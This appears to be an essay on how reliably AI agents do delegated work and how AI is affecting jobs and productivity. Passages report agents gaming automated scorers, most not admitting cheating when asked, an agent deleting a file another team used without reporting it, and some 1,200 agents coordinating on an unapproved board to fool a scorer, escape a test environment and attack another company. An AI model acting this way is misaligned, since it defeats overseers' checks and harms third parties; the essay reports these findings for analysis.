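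Agents miss some of their own mistakes because they don't check their work. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and inspect them before handing them in, it did so in 97% of runs, up from 15%. Black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDFs and were obvious in an image of the page, disappeared. But serious formatting errors in slides fell only from 86% to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points.

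### Cheating and guessing

Some errors are hard to catch because the AI's work looks successful. In reward hacking, an agent satisfies whatever measures its success without doing the job as intended. The security company Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks and counts the runs in which they cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the rate at 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

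In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Anyone who checked only the free space would have thought the job was done.

The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, so small differences between models mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance.

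Cheating is much more common in some kinds of work. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) examined 22 models on hacking exercises, where an agent proves its success by finding a hidden piece of text. On average the models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. In the other passes they had, for example, looked up a published solution or read the answer from the test's own files. An employer who relied on the automatic check would have accepted roughly 15 bogus results in every 100 attempts. Strict instructions not to cheat reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more under a stricter prompt.

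Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated isn't a reliable check either. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five models it tested on hacking tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

Guessing causes a similar problem. When an AI admits it doesn't know something, only the attempt is wasted, because a person can take over at once, but a confident wrong answer can go unnoticed. Artificial Analysis takes the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it guessed instead of declining to answer. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its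 Gemini 4 Argon.

These figures cover only the questions a model doesn't get right, so they don't mean that 59% of all GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% of the questions correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest, so it gives wrong answers to about 5% of all the questions. A model that answered as many correctly but guessed on the rest as often as GPT-6.2 Astra does would give wrong answers to about 25%. The questions are deliberately hard, and a model that can look things up should do better.

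GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore among the models least likely to cheat but among those more likely to guess. An employer should worry more about shortcuts if the agent will tidy up a server, and more about invented facts if it will answer customers' questions.

### Software

Programming has nearly all the features that make work easy to hand over. The material is text, models can learn from a vast number of public examples, and a developer can run a program to see whether it works. Mistakes are usually easy to undo before release, since version-control software can restore the earlier code. Agents write new features, find bugs and run tests, often repeating the cycle many times before a person looks at the result.

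A code change can pass every automatic test and still be so convoluted that nobody wants to maintain it. That is why the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, which Artificial Analysis (2026) added to its main index in October, measures whether the person responsible for a project would accept an AI agent's change. The company also found that GPT-6.2 Sol was more likely than its predecessor to leave key facts out of its answers on another coding test, so newer models don't always need less checking. People still have to decide what to build and review changes for faults the tests would miss.

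Rebuilding the source code of old video games is an even better fit. Studios sell games as machine code, which computers can run but people can hardly read. Hobbyists reconstruct source code that produces the same program. This used to take teams of volunteers years, but by October 2026 they were using AI to do it, as 404 Media reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026). TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the work suits agents because software can automatically compare each result with the original. An agent can therefore fail thousands of times without a person having to check each attempt.

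A match with the original shows that the code works but not that a person can understand it. Choosing clear names and explaining how the game works still take judgment, and a hobbyist who wants to publish the code has to consider copyright. Many volunteers also did the work for its own sake. In October, the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing and said AI had broken the community side of the hobby.

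### Machine-checked mathematics

Proof-checking languages such as Lean make long proofs more feasible for an AI that makes mistakes. A mathematician or an AI writes the proof as code, and the software accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. One false step can ruin a long proof, but the software rejects a faulty step at once and the AI can try another. The chance of success therefore doesn't shrink with each step the way it does for an unsupervised agent.

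In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, was ready a day later. OpenAI published both versions eight days after the discovery, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

Lean does not check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about. A person has to do that by reading the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. People also choose which problems matter and try to understand why a result is true.

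When a proof has no Lean version, people have to check it. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast new method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that they said AI had produced the main ideas and their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. This work took expert time, but much less than solving the problem themselves would have.

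### Customer support

Customer support is digital and repetitive, and companies have records of past conversations to use as examples. An AI can answer a question about opening hours, find a parcel or reset a password. But each conversation is short, so human checking takes a lot of time relative to the work itself. If a request takes an employee ten minutes and a supervisor needs five minutes to review the AI's answer, the AI has to succeed on more than half of requests to save any time.

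A company can keep checking cheap by having support agents review an AI's suggested replies during the conversation. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents whose employer introduced an assistant of this kind. It raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced agents gained the most, while the best agents worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality. The assistant used a model several generations older than today's, so the study is better evidence about this way of dividing the work than about how much current AI could do.

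If the AI replies without an employee's review, the customer becomes the main check on its answers. Customers can tell whether a password reset worked, but they usually can't tell whether an answer about the refund policy is correct. For questions like that, a model that passes the conversation to an employee when it is unsure may be more valuable than a slightly more accurate one that guesses. Employees would still handle unusual cases, disputes and probably decisions to give customers large refunds or other compensation.

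### Prescriptions in Utah

Some narrow medical work can meet the conditions, though medicine in general looks like a poor candidate because a wrong prescription can do serious harm. In a pilot that began in Utah in October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, which limits the damage from a bad choice. Patients who need anything else still have to see a clinician.

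*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot in which physicians check the AI's decisions less as evidence builds up. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample. The pilot probably saves little physician time until this last stage, when most prescriptions go out without individual review.

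Five hundred cases can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If physicians found no serious mistakes among 500 patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or about one patient in 170. Regulators might reasonably accept that uncertainty for a mild skin treatment, but for a drug where a mistake could kill the patient, they would need far more cases or a permanent check on every prescription. The staged approach therefore extends most easily to treatments where errors are mild and show up quickly. Licensing and liability may slow it further.

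### What a drop-in remote worker would add

In all these cases, people have divided the work into pieces and built a way to check each piece. A drop-in remote worker would do much of that organising itself. No such system exists, so what follows is inference from the arithmetic above and the weaknesses of current agents.

A drop-in worker would carry out whole projects. A month-long project might consist of 20 tasks that would each take a person eight hours. If a manager spends half an hour explaining each task to an AI and an hour checking the result, the project takes 30 hours of the manager's time. With a drop-in worker, the manager might spend two hours on a briefing and four on a final review. But if the worker completed each task correctly only 95% of the time and never caught its errors, about two projects in three would contain a mistake. The worker would need to find most of its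 own errors before the final review, because the manager can't retrace a month of work in four hours.

Tests are beginning to cover projects of this size. AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis (2026) added to its index in September, gives models multi-week office projects with many linked tasks and thousands of files. Its Elo ratings don't show how many of the models' completed projects an employer would accept.

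AI that can coordinate with people could take over more work than AI that can only complete longer tasks. A drop-in worker could ask a colleague for a missing figure, notice that two departments want different things, and tell the manager when the original plan no longer makes sense. Jobs that consist almost entirely of digital tasks, which AI can only partly do today, would then become candidates for full automation. Bookkeeping, software maintenance and routine data analysis seem likely to come early because much of their output is easy to check. Brand strategy is just as digital but would probably come later, since a company may need a year to find out whether a strategy worked.

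A drop-in worker could also manage other agents, giving them tasks and checking their work. This could save more human time than anything else on the list, because once models succeed most of the time, the gain is limited by how long people spend checking the results. It would work only if the managing AI caught mistakes that the other agents missed, and copies of the same model are likely to miss the same ones.

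They may also share bad habits. Faisal reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a hacking test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. The agents coordinated well enough to break out of the test environment and attack another company, Hugging Face. An employer would want drop-in workers that can coordinate this well, but would also need a way to find out what they were coordinating to do.

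## Which work would still depend on people?

A drop-in remote worker could do the architect's drawings and write her emails to the planning office, but somebody would still have to visit the flat to measure it. The architect also knows which local builder turns up on time and has never written it down. The city may accept only permit applications signed by a licensed professional. The owners still have to choose between a bath and a larger bedroom, and they may enjoy working with her.

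Better AI would weaken some of these reasons faster than others. Building a robot that can measure rooms is an engineering problem, but legislators decide whether a person must sign the drawings, however good they are.

### Physical work

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a model for controlling robots. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions in ordinary language into movements. Google DeepMind tried it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, using a humanoid robot from Apptronik. The new model moved the robot's arms and hands while a second model kept track of the overall job. The robot picked loose metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers for the line. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,”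 Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

A factory manager couldn't decide much from that 96% success rate. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the task took, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line ran. If the robot had succeeded 24 times out of 25, its true success rate could be between about 80% and nearly 100%. And if the 96% applies to each bracket, a container of ten would be entirely correct only about two-thirds of the time.

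Some robots already in commercial use are more reliable. Roboticists interviewed for Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) put the reliability of warehouse picking robots above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%. Over 1,000 picks, a robot that succeeds 96% of the time leaves 40 problems for a person to fix, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time leaves one. If each problem takes three minutes to fix, the person spends two hours on the first robot's problems and three minutes on the second's.

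General-purpose language models can also control robots now, by writing and running code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of ten tasks from homes and light industry, using a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41.

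GPT-6.2 Astra never failed when it had to play a tune on a toy piano, add numbers on an abacus or fit a part onto a cart. Housework went much worse. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. These tests were also run in simulation, where dropping a plate has no consequences.

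Success rates on real robots are lower, though they are rising fast. The robotics company XDOF tests models on a two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. Dedicated robot models are improving too, but unevenly. Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, where its predecessor had always failed, but swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

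This progress has surprised people who know robots well. The designer of one set of challenges for humanoids thought that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors. The company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone, by training its model on more demonstrations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer admits he "wildly underestimated" what was possible. Physical skill therefore seems to be becoming a weaker reason to keep people in a job, perhaps quickly.

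### What a factory needs beyond a successful trial

Cost is a bigger obstacle for robots than for office software. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test on real robots in which the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each finished task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of model use, including the cost of failed attempts. Playground, whose business is testing robot models, projects that if the pace of improvement since September holds for a year, the best model will finish nine in ten, taking about three minutes and $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter.

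Even under Playground's optimistic projection, this would be an expensive way to do manual work. At $12 every three minutes, it would cost $240 an hour, many times what a person earns for loading dishwashers. The projected gain comes entirely from failing less often, and the price of each attempt stays the same. To compete with people at ordinary manual jobs, language models would also have to become much cheaper to run, or a smaller model would have to control the movements.

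A robot's hourly cost depends on how much it is used. Rivière and Denain estimate that Stretch, a machine that unloads boxes from containers, costs $300,000 to $500,000. Used 20 hours a day, 300 days a year, for five years, it would cost $10 to $17 an hour before repairs and electricity. A business that needed it for only two hours a day would pay ten times as much per hour. Work that comes in small amounts, such as restoring old violins, is therefore safer from specialised machines than moving boxes is. A general-purpose robot could change this, because it could restore violins in the morning and do other work in the afternoon.

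Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, according to Rivière and Denain, but they can partly make up for this by working longer hours. A robot that works at a third of human speed for 20 hours a day does nearly seven hours' worth of human work. Its slowness is acceptable for tasks like sorting parcels overnight, but not for urgent ones like rescuing someone from a burning house.

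Robots are harder to use safely outside factories. Vulcan, an Amazon robot that picks and stores items in warehouses, works in an area that people don't enter. A hospital ward can't separate robots from people this way, because the work is caring for patients. Unlike ordinary tools, robots might also be talked into doing harm. Google DeepMind has released a test with hundreds of harmful instructions disguised as normal requests. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier robot model, 凤凰网科技 reports. The test doesn't cover accidents, such as dropping a patient.

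There are also very few humanoid robots. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, counted more than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). 杨 (2026) reports in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* that, of the roughly 22,000 shipped in the first half of the year, over 60% went to entertainment, education and research, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. That means only about 4,000 went to factories and warehouses worldwide. By comparison, IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counts 5 million industrial robots in 2025, most of which repeat a fixed routine.

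Shipments of humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times those of a year earlier. If they quadrupled every year from about 55,000 in 2026, manufacturers would have shipped about 19 million by the end of 2030, or roughly one for every 200 workers worldwide. Few products grow that fast for that long. Politics could slow growth further, since five Chinese companies shipped about 86% of the humanoids in the first half, and the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

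Counting humanoid robots may understate the threat to manual jobs, because a machine doesn't have to do a job the way a person does. The dishwasher took over most dishwashing decades ago without hands, though people still load it. Rivière and Denain find that a humanoid is rarely the best design for industrial work. Firms can also rearrange a building around simpler robots, as Staples Canada did when it replaced the conveyors in its largest distribution centre. But nobody can rearrange every home, building site and burning house, and Rivière and Denain consider robots' inability to cope with unfamiliar places and objects the main thing holding them back. Plumbers and others who work in such places will probably keep their physical tasks longer than people who work at a fixed station.

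### Knowledge that nobody has written down

After a few months in an office, an employee knows things that aren't in the files, such as that the finance director hates pie charts and that one customer who says "no rush" expects the work by Friday. Some knowledge is even harder to pass on because the person who has it can't put it into words. For example, an experienced nurse can sense that a patient is about to get worse without being able to explain how.

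This makes delegation expensive, because somebody has to explain the background first. The earlier condition for delegation, a + c < pH, left this cost out. If explaining the background takes b hours and the same explanation serves n tasks, delegation saves time when

a + b/n + c < pH

Suppose an AI attempts a two-hour task in six minutes and succeeds 90% of the time. A person spends 15 minutes checking the result and does the task themselves if the AI has failed. If explaining the task takes 90 minutes and the explanation is useful only once, delegating takes three minutes longer on average than doing the task without AI. If the explanation covers ten similar tasks, delegating saves an average of 78 minutes on each. People who know an organisation well will therefore keep handling its one-off problems for longer than its routine work, even if the one-off problems are no harder.

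Better AI reduces b without anyone writing more down. If an AI has access to a firm's email, old drafts and recorded meetings, it can see that the finance director has sent back four pie charts and learn that she hates them. The customer-support assistant that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied had learned from past conversations, and it may have helped the least experienced agents most because it passed on habits that the best agents had never written down. Physical Intelligence's robots also learned the feel of turning a key from demonstrations.

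An AI can also share what it learns with its copies. When a veteran employee retires, her replacement starts almost from zero, but a firm that has taught an AI how a difficult customer thinks can use that knowledge in every later copy, so n in the formula becomes very large. This could make AI more attractive than people for work that takes years to learn, if it can learn on the job as people do and not only by keeping notes.

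Recording everything has limits, though. A colleague may admit over lunch that a project is failing but would never put it in a message her boss might read. If an employer records every meeting so an AI can learn from it, people will probably say the most useful things somewhere else. Employees who expect the AI to replace them have even less reason to teach it.

A drop-in worker could phone people and ask questions, but they might not tell it what they know. A planning official might tell an architect he has known for ten years which objection the committee really cares about, but tell an AI only what is on the website. On the other hand, some people are franker with a machine than with a manager, at least if they trust it not to repeat what they say. An intermediate superintelligence would probably understand an office faster than any new employee, so the knowledge left to people would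 be mainly what others refuse to share with it. That may keep some salespeople, diplomats and reporters in work, but it is a much narrower advantage than knowing how the office works.

### Law and accountability

Some occupations require more than skill. Governments license doctors, lawyers and, in many places, electricians, and ban other people from doing much of their work. When an engineer signs the design for a bridge, she becomes responsible for it. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires every company director to be a human being.

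One purpose of these rules is to ensure that someone has something to lose if the work is done badly. A negligent doctor can lose her licence, and a careless accountant can lose his job. An AI model has no savings to compensate a victim and no career to protect. An employer can stop using it, but that threat does not make the model more careful the way fear of dismissal does a person.

But a victim can sue even when no employee did the work. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares for bereaved relatives. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company confident in its AI could accept liability for the AI's mistakes and buy insurance, as it does for its employees' mistakes.

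Insurers may be wary of covering AI work because 10,000 copies of a model might all make the same mistake in the same week, and the claims would arrive together. Doctors rarely do this, which is why insurers can cover 10,000 of them. Even if insurers measure one copy's reliability over many cases, they learn little about how the copies might fail together after an update. I expect AI won't be widely used in high-stakes work until there are better ways to limit such failures, such as using several different models.

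Licensing rules also change for political reasons, and better AI is only one source of pressure to change them. Utah has let an AI prescribe acne treatments, while a neighbouring state with the same technology could keep its ban for decades. Professional associations have a financial interest in keeping such bans, but patients who can't get an appointment would benefit from ending them.

A rule that requires a person's approval can also stay in force while the work it creates for people shrinks. Suppose a firm's AI drafts 200 structural designs a week, and the law requires a licensed engineer to sign each one. An engineer who spends two hours on each design can check 20 in a 40-hour week, so the firm needs ten engineers. If each design takes only 12 minutes to check, one engineer can sign all 200.

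Signatures had become a formality in some jobs long before AI agents. In 2010, employees of US mortgage companies admitted to signing thousands of foreclosure documents a month without checking what was in them. A reviewer of AI work would face a subtler temptation to skip the checking, because the work would nearly always be right. After 300 sound designs in a row, it takes discipline to read the next one properly. Regulators could limit how many designs one engineer may sign, or plant deliberate errors to see whether she catches them, as airport security systems insert images of fake weapons to keep screeners alert. Without such measures, a signature requirement mostly protects the jobs of a few people who take the blame when a design fails.

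### Choosing what to do

An AI can work out how much each layout of a flat would cost and how much light it would let in, but the owners have to decide whether light matters more to them than storage. Similarly, a town has to decide whether it wants a bypass or a park, and a company has to decide whether to raise its dividend or open a second factory. A more intelligent AI can show people what would follow from each choice, but the decision would still depend on what they want.

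People rarely know exactly what they want when the work begins. The agent in Gray Swan's test that deleted another team's file had a clear goal of freeing up space, but nobody had told it to leave other people's work alone, because everyone in an office takes that for granted. Clients also discover their preferences along the way. The owners of the flat may ask for a bath and change their minds as soon as they see how little room it leaves.

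AI could do much of the work of finding out what clients want. It could show them twenty layouts in an afternoon, notice which ones they keep returning to, and ask why. An AI worker that did this well would take over a large part of what consultants and product managers do in meetings. The clients would still make the decision, which might take them an evening.

Choosing goals would leave people with a lot of power but not necessarily many jobs. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, and each raises one question a week that takes a person ten minutes to answer. Answering them all would take about 42 full-time employees. As the agents got better at predicting the answers, the company would need fewer people. A board of directors already sets the direction for thousands of employees in a handful of meetings a year, and it could do the same for agents.

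People can also give up choices without meaning to. An owner who asks an AI for three strategies and a recommendation lets it decide which options she considers. If she always accepts its recommendation, she is only formally in charge. That may be harmless for a choice like which printer to buy, and many savers are happy to let a fund pick their investments. It's a more serious problem for elected officials, because voters chose them to exercise judgment and can remove them if they dislike the results. An AI might predict what voters want more accurately than a legislator does, but voters have not given it the authority to decide for them.

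### When customers want a person

Some work would still depend on people because part of its value comes from a person having done it. People still watch human chess players, though a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and they watch sprinters, though motorcycles are faster. A congregation may believe that only an ordained priest can give a sacrament, and a memoir is worth less if nobody lived the life it describes.

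The need for people is less clear-cut in teaching and care. A parent may prefer a human maths tutor because she doubts that an AI can tell when her son is only pretending to understand. That preference would fade if AI became good at noticing. She may also want her son to have an adult outside the family who believes in him, and a better model might not replace that. Schools also look after children while their parents work, and an AI on a screen can't break up a fight. In personal care, some patients value a nurse's company, while others would rather have a machine help them wash.

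Even a lasting preference for people can lose to a large enough difference in price. Let v be the extra amount a customer would pay for a person over an equally good AI. The customer chooses the person when

v > price of the person − price of the AI

Suppose a counselling session costs $120 with a human and $100 with an AI, and a client would pay up to $50 more to see a human. At these prices she chooses the human. If the AI's price falls to $5, the human session costs $115 more and she switches to the AI, though her preference for a human is as strong as before. A survey that asks whether people prefer a human counsellor, without mentioning price, can't detect this switch.

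Some buyers will give up a preference for the traditional product when the alternative is much cheaper, as has happened with diamonds. Laboratory-grown diamonds are chemically the same as mined ones and cost far less. Many American couples now choose them for engagement rings, even though advertising had taught buyers for generations to want mined stones. Mined diamonds still sell, partly because they cost more. Human work could likewise become a status good, since a hand-sewn suit or a private chef would show that the buyer can afford somebody's time.

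Two things could keep demand for human services higher than the counselling example suggests. Customers who become richer may be willing to pay the extra $115, so demand depends heavily on who gains from AI. Cheap AI services may also bring in new customers. Someone who would never have booked a counsellor might start with an AI and later decide to see a person.

The preference is also easier to satisfy when customers can see who is doing the work. A concert audience can see that a pianist is playing, but a reader who pays more for a novel "written by a human" has to trust the seller, who can save a year's work by using AI. Labels and inspections might help, but they add to the price. Live and in-person work should therefore keep its premium better than anything a customer downloads. Care and teaching matter far more for employment than sport or art do, because a carer can help only a few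 people at a time, while one footballer can entertain a hundred million viewers.

### Jobs with more than one reason

One published taxonomy lists six groups of workers who might still have jobs in a rich country even after AI that outdoes people at all mental and physical work becomes widespread. They are people who explain to AI systems what others want, people whose work depends on human contact, people who make final decisions, artists whose own story is part of the appeal, craftspeople in small markets, and manual workers whose tasks vary too much for affordable robots.

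The list is useful because it shows how many jobs people could keep even if a machine were better at them. But it sorts whole occupations, and most occupations depend on people for several reasons that would weaken at different speeds. It places surgeons among the manual workers, with plumbers. Surgeons also need a licence, and many patients want to meet the person who will operate on them, so a robot with steadier hands would remove only one of three obstacles. The list places software developers among the people who explain what others want, because somebody has to talk to customers. A drop-in worker could hold many of those conversations by video, and once customers were used to that, there would be little reason to keep a person in the job.

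An occupation can survive and still employ far fewer people. If an AI did everything in an architect's office except the site visits and the signature, one architect might handle the work of five. Whether there would be enough extra work for the other four depends on prices and demand, not on which tasks AI can do.

The table shows what work would probably be left for people at each of the three reference points. The last two columns are inference, since neither system exists. A drop-in remote worker has no body by definition, so it would change physical work only indirectly, for example by planning it.

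| Why people are needed | Today's AI | Drop-in remote worker | Intermediate superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical skill | Most manual work outside warehouses and fixed factory stations | Much the same manual work, with AI handling the planning and paperwork | Work for which robots are too scarce, expensive or dangerous |
| Unwritten knowledge | Projects that depend on an organisation's history and habits | Knowledge that takes years to pick up or that people share only in person | Information that people refuse to share with a machine |
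| Law and accountability | Licensed practice, required signatures, courts and company boards | The same roles, but possibly with fewer people signing more work | Whatever legislators still reserve for people |
| Choice of goals | Setting aims, defining tasks and judging results | Setting aims and settling conflicts between them | Final decisions by owners, voters and clients |
| Preference for a person | Most care and teaching, and nearly all worship, sport and live performance | The same, minus online services whose customers switch to save money | Services in which the person is part of what the customer is buying |

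## Why has the economy changed so little so far?

At the end of 2026, AI could do many of the tasks in an office job, but the US economy looked much as it had in 2022. Productivity was growing slightly faster than its long-run average, and unemployment was 4%. The clearest change was a shortage of jobs for people in their early twenties in occupations that AI can help with, and economists disagree about how much of the shortage was caused by AI.

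### Who uses AI, and for what?

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). More than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of US employees said they use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. The Census figure is lower than Gallup's 53% partly because the Census counts a bakery and a bank equally, though the bank employs far more people.

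In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, no more than in the previous survey.

AI companies can see which tasks people hand over to their models, which surveys like these don't show. In a 2026 study for Anthropic, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory compared the work people gave to Claude with a list of the tasks in about 800 occupations. They started from older ratings of each task's exposure to AI. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. They then checked which of the feasible tasks appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude, giving full weight to tasks people had automated and half weight to tasks people did together with the model.

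By the older ratings, AI could speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered only 33%. Coverage was highest for computer programmers, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry clerks had 67% coverage. About 30% of workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, had none.

The 33% figure excludes use of other companies' models. Giving collaborative use half weight also lowers it, since an occupation whose workers used Claude for every task, but always as a collaborator, would score only 50%. Even so, a lot of feasible work is missing from the usage data. For example, a model could help authorise drug refills and send them to pharmacies, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do this.

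### Output and employment

Productivity, measured as output per hour worked in businesses other than farms, rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output grew while total hours stayed the same, as one would expect if AI were replacing labour.

But quarterly figures are erratic, and the bureau's first estimate for this quarter was 3.6%. Over the whole year, productivity grew by 2.4%, revised from the 2.1% in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, compared with an average of 2.2% since 1947. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle. AI can't explain all of that improvement, because almost three of the years since 2019 came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

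Workers have received little of the recent gain. After inflation, hourly pay rose 0.7% over the year, and the labour share, the part of output that goes to workers as pay, fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share was already falling well before ChatGPT, but I would expect it to keep falling if firms used AI to produce more without hiring.

AI could be having a modest effect that can't be detected in these figures. Suppose the 16% of employees who use AI daily each save one hour in eight and spend it on equally valuable work, while nobody else saves any time. Output per hour would then be about 2% higher than without AI. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT's release, that would add about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of the pandemic, interest rates and spending on data centres.

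The employment figures are just as ambiguous. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, while unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Economists had expected 90,000 new jobs, and revisions subtracted 78,000 jobs from the September and October figures, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The survey's margin of error is more than 100,000 jobs, so employment may have risen in November. An October analysis by Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

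### Young workers in exposed occupations

National totals could hide large changes for particular groups. The best-known evidence of this comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The paper sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

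Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). In July 2025, this shortfall was 15%.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%. Employment among young people seems to be falling more because of reduced hiring than because of dismissals. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising in occupations where AI mostly helps people with their work.

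One possible reason is that new graduates mainly offer textbook knowledge, which AI also has, while older colleagues know things they learned on the job. A study by Scott Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas supports this, finding that the extra pay for experience is growing in AI-exposed occupations (described in Fortune, 2026). Davis argued that AI lets experienced workers delegate routine tasks and concentrate on more valuable ones.

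Even if AI had caused the whole shortfall, and the shortfall were as large nationwide, the effect on total employment would be small. Workers aged 22 to 25 are about 8% of the US workforce. If two-fifths of them are in the most exposed occupations, the missing jobs amount to less than 1% of all employment, and some of the people who would have held those jobs have found other work.

### Did AI cause the gap?

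Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or account for remote work and sensitivity to interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT was released. Their sample has few small firms and includes only firms that survived the whole period, and the gap is larger in it than in national surveys.

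Government records show a similar decline, so it probably isn't limited to ADP's customers. In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), the Census Bureau economist Lee Tucker compared combinations of industry and state. In the fifth most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release.

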